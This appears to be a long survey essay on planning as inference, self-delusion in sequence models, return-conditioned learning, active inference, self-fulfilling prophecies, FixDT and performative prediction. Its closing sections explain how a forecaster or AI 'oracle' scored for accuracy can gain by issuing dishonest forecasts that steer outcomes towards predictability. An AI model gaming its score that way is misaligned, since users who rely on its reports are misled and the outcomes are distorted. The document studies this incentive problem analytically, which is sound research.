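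In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem comes from using the wrong kind of inference. Ordinary conditioning sums over everything unknown, including the agent's own future actions. A planner should instead average only over what it doesn't control and choose the best of its possible actions. They show that this is a distinct type of inference and that the types used in earlier work are adequate only when the world has little randomness.

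Their version also has a setting for the agent's attitude to risk. When it is close to zero, the agent maximises expected reward, and higher settings make it seek risk. In the example with the 10% bridge, the robot would switch from the long way to the bridge at a setting of about 0.77, and ordinary inference corresponds to a setting of 1. So picking the best action doesn't remove the optimism unless the risk setting is also low.

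Another problem is that the agent collects the entropy bonus every time it makes a choice. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can either take one point and stop, or do something that earns nothing and may bring it back to the same choice. If the chance of coming back is 90%, the agent with the bonus takes the point on only 22% of its visits, because each return brings another bonus. Tolpin's proposal instead treats the whole policy as the unknown and weights each policy by e to the power of its expected reward. It never infers states or transitions from success, so wanting success doesn't distort the world model. This agent takes the point with probability 73%, however likely it is to come back. In one-step problems, including both bridge examples, the two repairs give the same answer.

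Holding the world fixed also assumes that the agent knows how the world works. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, show how badly an agent can do when it lacks this knowledge. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1. A second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. All the others give slightly less than 1. It makes sense to try the second action once, since that gives up at most 3 points and shows which case is true. But the framework uses only the action's expected reward, which is zero if both cases are equally likely. With a hundred actions and unscaled rewards, the agent would try it about once in 270 attempts.

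The framework's "probability of being optimal" is therefore misleading. It gives the unknown action about 0.4%, although that action has a 50% chance of being best. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare the framework with Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible world at random, according to its probability, and takes the best action for that world. That agent tries the unknown action half the time until it learns whether the action is best.

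Plain conditioning would do a little better here than the repaired version, because averaging e² and e⁻² gives the unknown action more weight than a certain reward of 1. Optimism can be useful when a failed trial does little harm and the agent remembers the result, but it is much less useful when failure does serious harm.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

An agent can also distort its world model by treating its own choices as evidence, even if it doesn't assume that it will succeed. This mistake confuses conditioning on an observed value with intervening to set it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) uses the example of a farmer's sprinkler, whose running time depends on the season. Suppose it runs longest in the dry months. A visitor who finds that it has been on for an hour can infer that it is probably the dry season and that there has been little rain. If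 the visitor turns it on for an hour, the sprinkler wets the pavement just as much, but the visitor learns nothing about the season.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows what happens when a sequence model, a system that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, misses this distinction. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert had been told.

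The model works well as a forecaster. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of one half. If the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random from its own forecast, say box 1. It then updates on this choice as it did on the expert's, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that one. The chosen box still has a 50% chance of containing a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

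The solution is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention. The choice is then not evidence of where the prize was, so the probability of finding it stays at one half. The model can still learn from the effects of its actions, such as what it sees inside the box after opening it.

A model that mistakes its own choices for an expert's can become more confident that a slot machine is the best one even after losing on it. Suppose there are five machines, and the best pays out 75% of the time while the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model tries machine 3 and gets nothing. The loss should lower the odds that machine 3 is the best by a factor of three. But the model also treats its choice as an expert's, which raises those odds by a factor of six. The odds therefore double, and the model's probability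 that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%.

Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, with twenty rounds per run. The model that conditioned on its own actions settled on the best machine in one run and on a wrong one in the other two. The model that treated its actions as interventions was playing the best machine nearly every time by the end of all three runs. Three runs only illustrate the difference, but the arithmetic explains it.

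The same thing can happen when a language model continues a text that it partly wrote itself. The model has learned that a person's words are evidence about what that person knows. Its own earlier words provide no such evidence, but it can mistake them for a person's because they look the same on the page. If those words later end up in its training data, they can also seem to confirm its mistakes.

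Correcting this distortion requires knowing what causes what. If someone had waited for the model to choose a box and then put the prize in it, the model's certainty would be justified. Training a model to intervene is also harder than training it to predict. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act while an expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals at each step what they would have done. Recordings of the expert generally aren't enough, because they don't show what would have happened after the model did something different. In 2021 the researchers described learning from recordings in this setting as an open problem.

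Self-delusion wouldn't arise if the model could observe which box held the prize, because conditioning and intervening would then give the same answer. Their answers differ only slightly when the observations quickly reveal the hidden facts, which Ortega and colleagues think happens in many practical settings.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Ortega and colleagues connect self-delusion with the bridge problem by pointing out that choosing a goal is itself an action. When an agent conditions on reaching its goal, it treats something it chose as something it observed. The robot raised its estimate for the bridge because it had chosen to assume it would arrive.

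Some learning systems do this by design. A Decision Transformer trains on records of past attempts and learns to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward the attempt went on to earn. The user then enters a high total, and the system takes the actions it predicts. In effect, it predicts what people did when things went well. If travellers had tried the bridge and the long way equally often, 36% of those who arrived would have crossed the bridge, and the system would cross it 36% of the time.

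Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this with a gambling problem. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and a third also loses on average. The records contain all three equally often. Of the attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third were lucky gambles. A system that copies these attempts gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, although the safe action would earn 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the records already describe the lucky attempts accurately.

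They also trained systems on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048 and on Connect Four against an opponent that ignores the rightmost column 20% of the time. The table shows each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

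(The paper is inconsistent about Connect Four, as it elsewhere reports that the return-conditioned system never averaged more than 0.2.) CQL is a standard method that estimates the average future reward of each action. Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER. It groups past attempts so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help predict how the world responded. It then labels each attempt with its group's average reward, so a lucky gamble gets the same low label as an unlucky one. In the game 2048, ESPER came closer to the requested score with more data, while the return-conditioned system did no better with five million recorded steps than with a twentieth as many.

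Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, a system of this kind reliably achieves the result it is asked for only if knowing the result would not change the probabilities of how the world responds to its actions. Sergey Levine's repair imposes the same requirement by holding those probabilities fixed. ESPER has to learn from data how to meet it, which can fail if the world is hard to model, and its training is sensitive to the settings used.

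Many popular tests hide the problem because they involve little chance. When the same actions always have the same results, copying the actions that led to a past success is sensible because they will work again.

### Whether movement requires false beliefs

A designer would want to remove all of these distortions, but some supporters of active inference think at least one distortion is necessary for an agent to move. Their argument concerns the design that acts on forecasts, such as a brain that raises an arm by predicting that it is up. Until the arm moves, the prediction is false, and signals from nerves in the muscles conflict with it. An ordinary predictor would revise the prediction to match those signals, and the arm would stay where it was.

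The proposed solution is that the brain temporarily gives sensory signals less weight. Suppose it predicts that an arm is raised by 30 degrees while sensory signals indicate zero. If both have the same weight, the brain's estimate drops to 15 degrees, and half the intended movement is lost. If the prediction has nine times the weight, the estimate stays at 27 degrees, and reflexes then contract the muscles to make it true. As a side effect, people become less sensitive to sensations while moving, which is called sensory attenuation.

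In *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, Wiese argues that this low weight is a false representation. The weight is supposed to reflect how reliable the senses are, and they haven't become less reliable just because the person is about to move. The error is useful, because correcting it would stop the movement. Wiese doesn't base the argument on the prediction that the arm is already up, because that prediction might count as a kind of desire, and a desire isn't false just because it is unfulfilled.

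The evidence comes largely from studies of touch. Most people can't tickle themselves. When people feel a force on a finger and try to reproduce it by pressing with another finger, they press too hard, but they can match the force when they use a joystick to control a robot. People with schizophrenia make a smaller error.

An older theory explains these effects without any false beliefs. In this theory, the brain sends a copy of each muscle command to a system that predicts the result, and people feel predictable sensations less strongly. Wiese replies that movement also weakens sensations caused by an experimenter, which can't be predicted from the person's own commands. In a 2015 experiment by van Doorn and co-workers, a device secretly altered people's movements as they tried to tickle themselves. This made the touch less predictable but no more ticklish. An earlier study found the opposite,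 perhaps because its participants noticed the changes, though Wiese grants that this explanation may need more testing.

These results support the idea that the brain turns down its senses during movement, but they are weaker evidence that it has to. Wiese's conclusion depends on active inference being the right account of how movement starts. The results are also consistent with a brain that sends ordinary motor commands and turns down its senses for some other reason.

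Vance (2017), in *Action Prevents Error*, doubts that turning down the senses could work for a whole movement. Someone reaching for a cup keeps correcting the reach, which requires an accurate estimate of where the hand is. In active inference, the pathways that make this estimate also have to predict where the hand should be. The brain would have to switch between the two several times during one reach, and it isn't clear how it would keep track of its target while estimating the hand's actual position.

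Vance also discusses patients who have lost the nerve signals that report the position of their limbs. According to active inference, the signal to a muscle is the difference between the predicted and the reported position. If the prediction is 30 degrees and the report is 10, the signal is 20. Without a report it would be 30, so these patients should overshoot badly. Many do move poorly. But with his eyes closed, one patient reached as accurately as healthy people when he moved fast, and did worse only at slow and natural speeds. Another could still draw figures of eight in the air and drive his old car, though he couldn't learn to drive a new one. The brain might have learned to send different predictions to compensate, but Vance knows of no evidence that patients go through such relearning, and it would be odd if this worked for the old car and not for the new one.

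In Vance's alternative, commands and predictions travel separately. The brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to make an accurate prediction of what the person will sense. The arm then moves as predicted, which prevents the error that would have occurred if it had stayed still. This explains the fast reaches, because a fast movement leaves little time to use feedback even in a healthy person. But Vance's account faces the difficulty that Wiese raises about touch, because a copy of the command can't explain why sensations from outside also become weaker.

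We don't yet know which account of the human brain is right, but a robot's designer doesn't need to know. Ordinary motor controllers send commands without first predicting that the movement has happened, so a machine can move without having a false belief about its arm.

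## Self-fulfilling beliefs and the choice between them

Some beliefs affect the thing they are about. A patient who expects a pill to relieve pain may feel less pain as a result, and a bank can fail because its depositors expect it to. Wishful thinking about a bridge is a mistake because wanting it to be up does nothing to keep it up. In cases like the pill and the bank, however, several different beliefs might each turn out to be accurate, so an agent needs some way to choose between them.

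We can describe how a belief affects an event with a response function, f. If someone gives the event probability p, then f(p) is the probability it would actually have. For tomorrow's rain, the function is flat because the chance of rain is the same whatever anyone believes. A belief p is accurate only if f(p) = p, and we call such a belief a fixed point.

### A run on a bank

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), which begins with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and the bank fails within two days. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. He adds that it perpetuates "a reign of error", because whoever started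 the rumour can cite the failure as proof that they were right.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes the definition more exact by requiring that the outcome would have been different if the depositors had believed something else. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the cause. The depositors think they found out that the bank was insolvent, when they made it so. This requirement excludes British drivers, who keep left because they expect others to and know that this is the reason. An agent that understands how its beliefs affect the world is more like the drivers, but its predictions still count as self-fulfilling here because they help to cause what they predict.

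Suppose a bank has three large depositors and fails if at least two of them withdraw. A newspaper publishes a probability p that the bank will fail, and each depositor independently withdraws with that probability. All three withdraw with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the newspaper could publish any of these and be right. But 0.5 is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 0.45, the bank's chance of failing is 0.425. If it then corrects its forecast to 0.425, the chance drops to 0.389, and further corrections give 0.336, 0.263 and 0.171, moving towards 0. Forecasts that start at 0.55 move towards 1 in the same way.

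The middle fixed point therefore repels nearby beliefs, while the outer two attract them, because the slope of f differs between them. At 0.5 the slope is 1.5, so each correction makes a small error about 1.5 times as large. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so each correction nearly eliminates a small error. A newspaper that always corrects its last forecast will end up with an accurate one, but whether the bank survives depends on the newspaper's first forecast.

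### Whether a public forecast can be correct

Some economists used to doubt that accurate public forecasts were possible. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts can defeat themselves, because people react to them. Suppose farmers plant more wheat when they expect a high price, so that a forecast of P dollars a bushel leads to an actual price of 8 − 0.6P dollars. A forecast of $6 then leads to a price of $4.40, and a forecast of $4 leads to a price of $5.60.

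A forecast of 5 dollars, however, produces a price of 5. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct forecast exists whenever the response is continuous and the quantities are bounded. For a single probability, the graph of f is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many quantities at once. Simon applied the theorem to election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the trailing one.

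The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the farmers responded only half as strongly, for example, the correct forecast would be 6.15 dollars instead of 5. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a market economy under uncertainty and concluded that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

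Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is sometimes possible even when a correct private one isn't. In the example of the three depositors, a forecaster who tells nobody can't know which rumour they will hear, but a forecaster they all trust can make either 0 or 1 come true by announcing it.

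Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed how to find accurate forecasts without knowing the response function. The forecaster publishes a forecast, observes the outcome, adjusts its rule, and repeats this many times. The final forecaster then picks at random among the rules used along the way. Its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes about four times as many. This suits a school that makes predictions about thousands of pupils, but it is less useful to a newspaper writing about a bank that can fail only once.

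Perdomo's method doesn't need the response to a forecast to be continuous, and in practice the response often isn't. School counsellors, for instance, may give extra attention to every pupil whose predicted chance of success is below some cut-off. Suppose an event has probability p + 0.01 when the forecast p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 when it is higher. No single forecast is a fixed point, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average.

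Being right in this sense may not be very useful. In this example, the event becomes almost a coin toss, and the forecast gives no indication of whether it will happen. A forecast of 0 would be slightly wrong, because the event would then happen 1% of the time, but the average squared error would be 0.01 instead of 0.25. So a fixed point can be the worst forecast by the usual measures of accuracy.

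### When the evidence fits every belief

In her 2013 work on epistemic decision theory, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described an extreme case called Leap. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If he jumps with a degree of belief x that he will succeed, his chance of success is x, for any x between 0 and 1. Greaves asks what degree of belief he should have.

Here f(p) = p, so every belief is a fixed point. Suppose Bob has jumped many times before. When he was 30% confident he succeeded 30% of the time, and when he was 90% confident he succeeded 90% of the time. He can infer the response function from this evidence, but the evidence doesn't favour one belief over another. Greaves considers an approach in which the agent keeps adjusting its degrees of belief until they reach an equilibrium. That approach seems to permit any belief in this case. If Bob wants to live,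 the obvious choice is to be certain that he will make the jump.

Holding a self-fulfilling belief makes it accurate, so it isn't wishful thinking. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short forum post, gives self-confidence as an everyday example. People who think they can improve may work at it and become competent, while people who doubt it may give up, and both turn out to be right. The post recommends choosing whichever of these beliefs is most productive.

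### FixDT

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has developed this recommendation into a sketch of a decision theory called FixDT, for "fixed-point decision theory". He credits the name to Scott Garrabrant and the ideas to Garrabrant, himself and several others. A FixDT agent begins with a response function instead of a set of probabilities. This function represents the agent's view of what would happen if it adopted any given set of probabilities. Ordinary beliefs are the special case in which the function is flat, meaning the agent thinks that the probabilities it adopts make no difference to what happens.

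The agent then settles on probabilities that meet two constraints. The epistemic constraint is that they must be a fixed point, meaning the agent believes that adopting them would not make them wrong. The instrumental constraint is that they must have the highest expected utility of all the fixed points. If the newspaper used FixDT and wanted the bank to survive, it would publish 0.

Sometimes no belief satisfies the epistemic constraint. One example is the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the agent gives it less than one half, the sentence is true and should have had probability 1; otherwise, it is false and should have had probability 0. Demski avoids this by requiring the agent's response function to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point. The function can then drop very steeply around one half but can't jump, and he suggests thinking of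 this as a limit on how precisely the agent knows its own beliefs.

An agent that can't hide its reasoning from itself can't simply believe whatever would have the best effects, so it is restricted to fixed points. Suppose Bob's chance of success is 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the chance he believes he has. The only fixed point is 0.5. Being certain of success would raise his chance to 0.8, but if he chose certainty for that reason, he would really believe 0.8. His chance would then be 0.68, and once he took that into account it would be 0.61, and so on down to 0.5. People can sometimes hide their reasoning from themselves, but an agent that does so no longer has an accurate picture of its situation.

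Another of Greaves's cases shows what the constraint rules out. Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out to play. If she is certain that there is one, each will come out with probability one half. The false belief lets her be certain, and right, about the other ten children, which lowers her total squared error from 2.5 to 1. Joyce and Weatherson note that this is the only one of Greaves's cases that is a problem for every form of consequentialism (the view that we should judge beliefs by their results) she discusses. FixDT doesn't allow the false belief, because the child is there whatever Emily believes.

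Demski extends the theory from choosing beliefs to choosing actions by wiring the agent's motors to its beliefs. For example, a motor might turn on whenever the agent's probability that it will turn on is above some threshold. Believing that the motor will be on and believing that it will be off are then both fixed points, so picking the better fixed point also picks the better action. The agent doesn't need a list of possible actions, because anything in the world that responds to its probabilities counts as an action.

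FixDT is a version of the design that acts on forecasts, in which a creature that predicted it would stay in bed would stay there, with an added rule for which forecast to make. The forum post on fixed points also claims that people who could predict themselves well enough would never act against their own better judgement. A commenter objected that the part of a person that makes plans isn't always the part that controls the body. Someone might predict perfectly that they will stay in bed, and wish they wouldn't. In FixDT's terms, getting up isn't a fixed point for that person.

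### A mistake that never costs anything

The theory would be much less useful if someone had to program in how every motor responds to the agent's beliefs. The agent should be able to learn what it controls, but Demski doubts that it can. He says his argument isn't a formal proof, but a small example shows the problem.

Suppose a robot wants its motor to be on. If the robot believes the motor will turn on with probability p, the motor actually turns on with probability 3p² − 2p³, the same curve as the bank's. So the motor turns on if the robot is certain it will, and stays off if the robot is certain it won't. The robot also takes seriously a false hypothesis, that the motor turns on with probability p/2. It doesn't know which hypothesis is right, so it averages the two with equal weight.

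At a belief of 1, the true hypothesis predicts 1 and the false one predicts 0.5, so the average is 0.75 and a belief of 1 is no longer a fixed point of the robot's overall view. The only fixed point left is 0, so the robot concludes that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted exactly this, so neither gains any weight, and the robot never learns that it could have turned the motor on.

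The outcome depends on the starting weights. If the robot had given the true hypothesis a weight of 90%, it would have kept a good fixed point at about 0.94. The motor would then have turned on 99% of the time, compared with the 47% that the false hypothesis predicted. The false hypothesis would soon have lost its influence. In this example, the good fixed point disappears if the true hypothesis starts with a weight below 80%.

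Demski compares this to a known weakness of futarchy, a proposed form of government in which betting markets forecast the effects of policies and the government adopts the one with the best forecast. Someone who dislikes a policy can bet heavily that it would be a disaster. If the government then rejects the policy, nobody finds out whether the bet was right, and the market returns the money. He thinks decision markets, a scheme by Caspar Oesterheld, may be the best remedy for futarchy, but he has no specific proposal for combining them with FixDT.

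He is more hopeful about fixed points that attract. When the robot's belief is 0.9, the motor turns on with probability 0.97, so a hypothesis that pulls the belief up towards 1 predicts better than one that leaves it unchanged. The fixed point at 0.5 repels. When the belief is 0.52, the true probability is 0.53, so a hypothesis that pulls the belief back towards 0.5 predicts worse.

An agent that can learn only attracting fixed points may still do badly, because these can be terrible even when the repelling ones are excellent. An attracting fixed point also draws in an agent only if the agent gets close enough to it. The robot never finds the attracting fixed point at 1 because it is stuck at 0.

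### Two repairs from active inference

Which fixed points attract depends on the wiring. We could give the robot a different motor that also has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1 but turns on with probability 0.83 when the robot's belief is 0.9. This motor pulls beliefs towards 0.5. The robot could learn to expect the motor to be on half the time, but it couldn't learn to switch it on or off reliably. A motor that turns on with probability exactly equal to the belief, as in Leap, doesn't help either, because then no fixed point attracts.

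Demski calls a motor "friendly" if its designer has made it easy for the agent to learn to use. He considers building one with an idea from active inference, that of skewing beliefs towards success. For example, the motor could move the robot's probability halfway towards the desired outcome before acting. A belief of 0.2 would then turn the motor on with probability 0.6, a belief of 0.6 with probability 0.8, and the only fixed point would be 1. The robot could no longer learn the bad fixed point, but it has no use for it.

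He objects that the motor now needs information about which outcome is desirable, so it makes part of the decision. The more it skews the probabilities, the more good fixed points become learnable, and the natural end point is a motor that takes the best action given the agent's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory. Such a machine might work perfectly well, but he is objecting to the hope that FixDT could do without a separate step for choosing actions.

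The other repair is to bias the beliefs. Demski imagines a news network that reports how many banks are likely to suffer runs. The network knows that its reports can cause runs, so it follows FixDT. It reports as accurately as it can, and if several reports would be accurate, it picks the one that leads to the fewest runs. But each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast. Its honest reporters raise their forecasts to match, and the runs increase again. At that rate, the number of runs per week would double in about 14 weeks.

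The network's executives therefore ask the reporters to cut every honest forecast by 10%. If the reporters would have forecast 100 runs, they now report 90, and about 94.5 happen. If they use 94.5 as the next honest forecast and cut it again, the number of runs falls by 5.5% a week and halves in about three months.

Demski sees two problems with this apparent success. First, the published numbers are no longer what the network believes, and if it isn't trying to be accurate, it has little reason to use probabilities at all. Second, viewers may notice the cut and correct for it, in which case runs go back to growing by 5% a week. Whether the bias works depends on whether the world responds to the number the agent announces or to the belief behind it. Demski concludes that it will work in some cases and fail in many of the interesting ones.

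In this example, if there are always 5% more runs than forecast, the only fixed point is zero, at least until runs have hit every bank in the network. A forecast of zero would be both accurate and best for everyone, but this fixed point is unstable, so a single unexpected run would be enough to make forecasts and runs start rising again.

### Whether exploring would help

Several readers thought Demski was too pessimistic. One compared the undiscovered fixed point to the possibility that doing a handstand under a full moon would bring about utopia. Nobody will ever find out, and we don't usually count this against a theory of learning. Demski partly accepted the comparison, but he felt that an agent ought to be able to learn how its own motors work. That seems right, since how to turn on a motor is a much more ordinary thing to want to learn.

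The same reader suggested that the agent could explore. If its beliefs push outwards everywhere around some region, there must be a repelling fixed point inside, and the agent can test it. Demski answered that exploration can never confirm a fixed point the agent didn't already believe in, unless the agent breaks the epistemic constraint. He also thought that a hypothesis supporting a repelling fixed point would not be reliably rewarded for it and would eventually lose its influence. The reader replied that once the agent adopts the new fixed point, any hypothesis that ruled it out makes a wrong prediction and loses weight.

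The robot's case suggests that both are partly right. If the robot believed 1 for a while, the motor would turn on each time. The true hypothesis gave this a probability of 1 and the false one gave it one half, so each trial would double the odds in favour of the true hypothesis. After two trials the true hypothesis would have a weight of 80%, and a good fixed point would reappear at 0.75. But on the first trial the robot would have to be certain that the motor would turn on, even though its overall view gave that a probability of only 0.75.

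Experimenters who study placebos face a similar problem, and they solve it by misleading people. Biggs describes giving some patients a painkiller openly and others the same drug secretly through a drip. The difference in pain between the two groups is the effect of belief. An agent that wanted to measure its own response function this way would have to mislead itself.

Another commenter thought the theory could work if it used only attracting fixed points and was made sequential, with the agent updating on a long history of what happened. The commenter's example has two switches, each up or down. The agent controls one and a fair coin sets the other, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

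Suppose there are two switches. The controlled switch goes up whenever the agent's probability for "up" is above one half, and the other follows a fair coin. An agent that thinks each switch is equally likely to be the controlled one can believe that each will go up with probability 0.75. This belief is a fixed point because 0.75 is the average of 1 and 0.5, the probabilities that the controlled switch and the coin-following switch will go up. The controlled switch then goes up every round, so the first time either switch goes down, the agent knows that switch is following the coin. This takes two rounds on average.

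The result depends on the switch responding sharply. If it followed the gentler curve 3p² − 2p³, the agent's only fixed point would be a probability of 0.5 for each switch. At 0.5 the controlled switch behaves like the coin, so the agent could never learn from its history which switch it controlled. To find out, it would again have to hold a belief it expected to be wrong.

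## What accuracy scores reward when predictions change outcomes

A FixDT agent that faces several accurate forecasts picks the one with the best consequences. Most forecasters have no such rule and are instead trained or paid to be accurate, as measured by a score. If a forecast can't affect the outcome, a well-designed score gives the forecaster no reason to misreport its probability. But if the forecast can affect the outcome, the forecaster can also improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict.

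A scoring rule is proper if honest probabilities get the best expected score, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Surprise and squared error are both strictly proper, and lower values are better for both. Squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

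### How a dishonest forecast can score best

Suppose a well-known critic announces a probability p that a new restaurant will survive its first year. The forecast influences diners, so the restaurant's actual chance of surviving is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only forecast that equals the chance it produces is 0.5, the fixed point of f.

| Forecast | Actual chance | Uncertainty of the outcome | Squared gap between forecast and chance | Expected loss |
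|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | **0.10** |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | **0.25** |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | **0.21** |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | **0.10** |

The expected loss is the sum of the two columns before it. The uncertainty, f(1 − f), is the loss that even a forecaster who announced the exact probability would incur. A critic who announces 1 overstates the restaurant's chance by 0.1, which adds only 0.01 to the loss, but the announcement cuts the uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.09.

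Announcing 0 scores just as well and gives the restaurant a 90% chance of closing. The best-scoring forecasts are therefore neither honest nor neutral, and the score gives the critic no reason to save the restaurant rather than ruin it.

If the critic has less influence, an honest forecast can score best. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, the penalty for announcing 0.5 is still 0.25, but the penalty for announcing 1 is 0.30, because that forecast raises the restaurant's chance only to 0.7. The threshold is a slope of one half. When the critic moves the forecast away from 0.5, the restaurant's chance moves by the slope times that amount, and the rest of the movement becomes error. Below a slope of one half, the error is larger than the movement in the chance, and it adds more to the penalty than the reduced uncertainty removes.

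The honest forecast scores best here only because the fixed point is exactly 0.5. If f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, the slope is the same but the fixed point is 0.6. An honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.240, while a forecast of 0.8 makes survival 68% likely and has an expected penalty of 0.232. The gain is small, but a critic who cared only about the score would overstate the chance of survival by 12 percentage points.

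Scoring by surprise doesn't solve the problem. In the first example, the critic would do best by announcing a survival probability of about 0.96, which makes survival 87% likely, or about 0.04, which makes closure 87% likely. Either way, the average surprise would be 0.46 nats, compared with 0.69 for the honest forecast. The critic stops short of certainty only because a wrong forecast made with certainty would be infinitely surprising.

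### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vocabulary for this subject. Its opening example is a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. The bank charges risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The bank's model therefore changes the data that people will later use to judge it.

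A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that results from using it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using this one. In the restaurant example, 0 and 1 are optimal and 0.5 is stable. If the critic announces 1, the chance becomes 90%, and a rival who takes that chance as given would do better with 0.9, so 1 is not stable.

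Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. Suppose the critic's first forecast is 1, and each retraining sets the next forecast to the survival rate that followed the last one. The next four forecasts are 0.9, 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70. The forecast reaches 0.55 after ten rounds and keeps falling towards 0.5. Each new forecast is the best response to the latest data, yet the critic's loss rises from 0.10 to nearly 0.25.

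Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function curves strongly enough and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. For squared error and a single probability, this means the slope of f must stay between −1 and 1. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of their conditions is missing. For example, if the event never happens when the forecast is at least one half and always happens when it is lower, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

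Smaller steps sometimes help retraining settle. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a regularised form of retraining that prevents large jumps between rounds. If f(p) = 1 − p, ordinary retraining from 0.9 alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, but a forecaster who moves only halfway towards f(p) reaches 0.5 in one step, and there the prediction matches the outcome.

Researchers disagree about which kind of model to aim for. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal and develops methods for minimising performative risk directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compares the problem to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. An optimal forecaster is like a first mover who takes the response into account.

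Whether this is desirable depends on what the loss measures. If a bank's loss is the money it loses on bad loans, the bank has good reason to consider its effect on borrowers. If the loss measures only accuracy, minimising it means making borrowers predictable, whether or not that is good for them or the bank.

### Why no scoring rule fixes this in general

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies an "oracle", an AI system that only makes predictions. The paper treats fixed points as the standard of honesty because a forecast far from the actual probability is a poor guide to decisions. It proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which that is the only fixed point, yet some other forecast scores better.

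Such cases are the norm. For a smooth response function drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. This is because a small departure from honesty adds very little to the penalty for inaccuracy and can reduce the penalty for uncertainty by much more. For the restaurant with a fixed point of 0.6 and a slope of 0.4, raising the forecast from 0.60 to 0.61 adds only 0.00004 for inaccuracy but removes about 0.0008 for uncertainty, more than twenty times as much.

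With two possible outcomes, there are two exceptions. The forecast may have no influence at the fixed point, or the fixed point may be where honest forecasts score worst. Under squared error, honest forecasts score worst at 0.5, which is also the fixed point in the example with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. This explains why the honest forecast could score best in that example.

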